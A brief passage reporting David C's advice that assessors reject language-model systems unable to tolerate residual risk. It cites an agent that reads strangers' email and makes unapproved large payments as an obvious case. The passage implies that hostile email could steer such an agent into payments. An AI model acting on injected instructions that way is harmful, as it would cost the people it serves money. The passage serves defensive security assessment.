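David C gives assessors one reason to reject a system. He writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. An agent that reads email from strangers and can make large payments without approval would be an obvious candidate for rejection, and an assessor could see that from its permissions before running any attacks.
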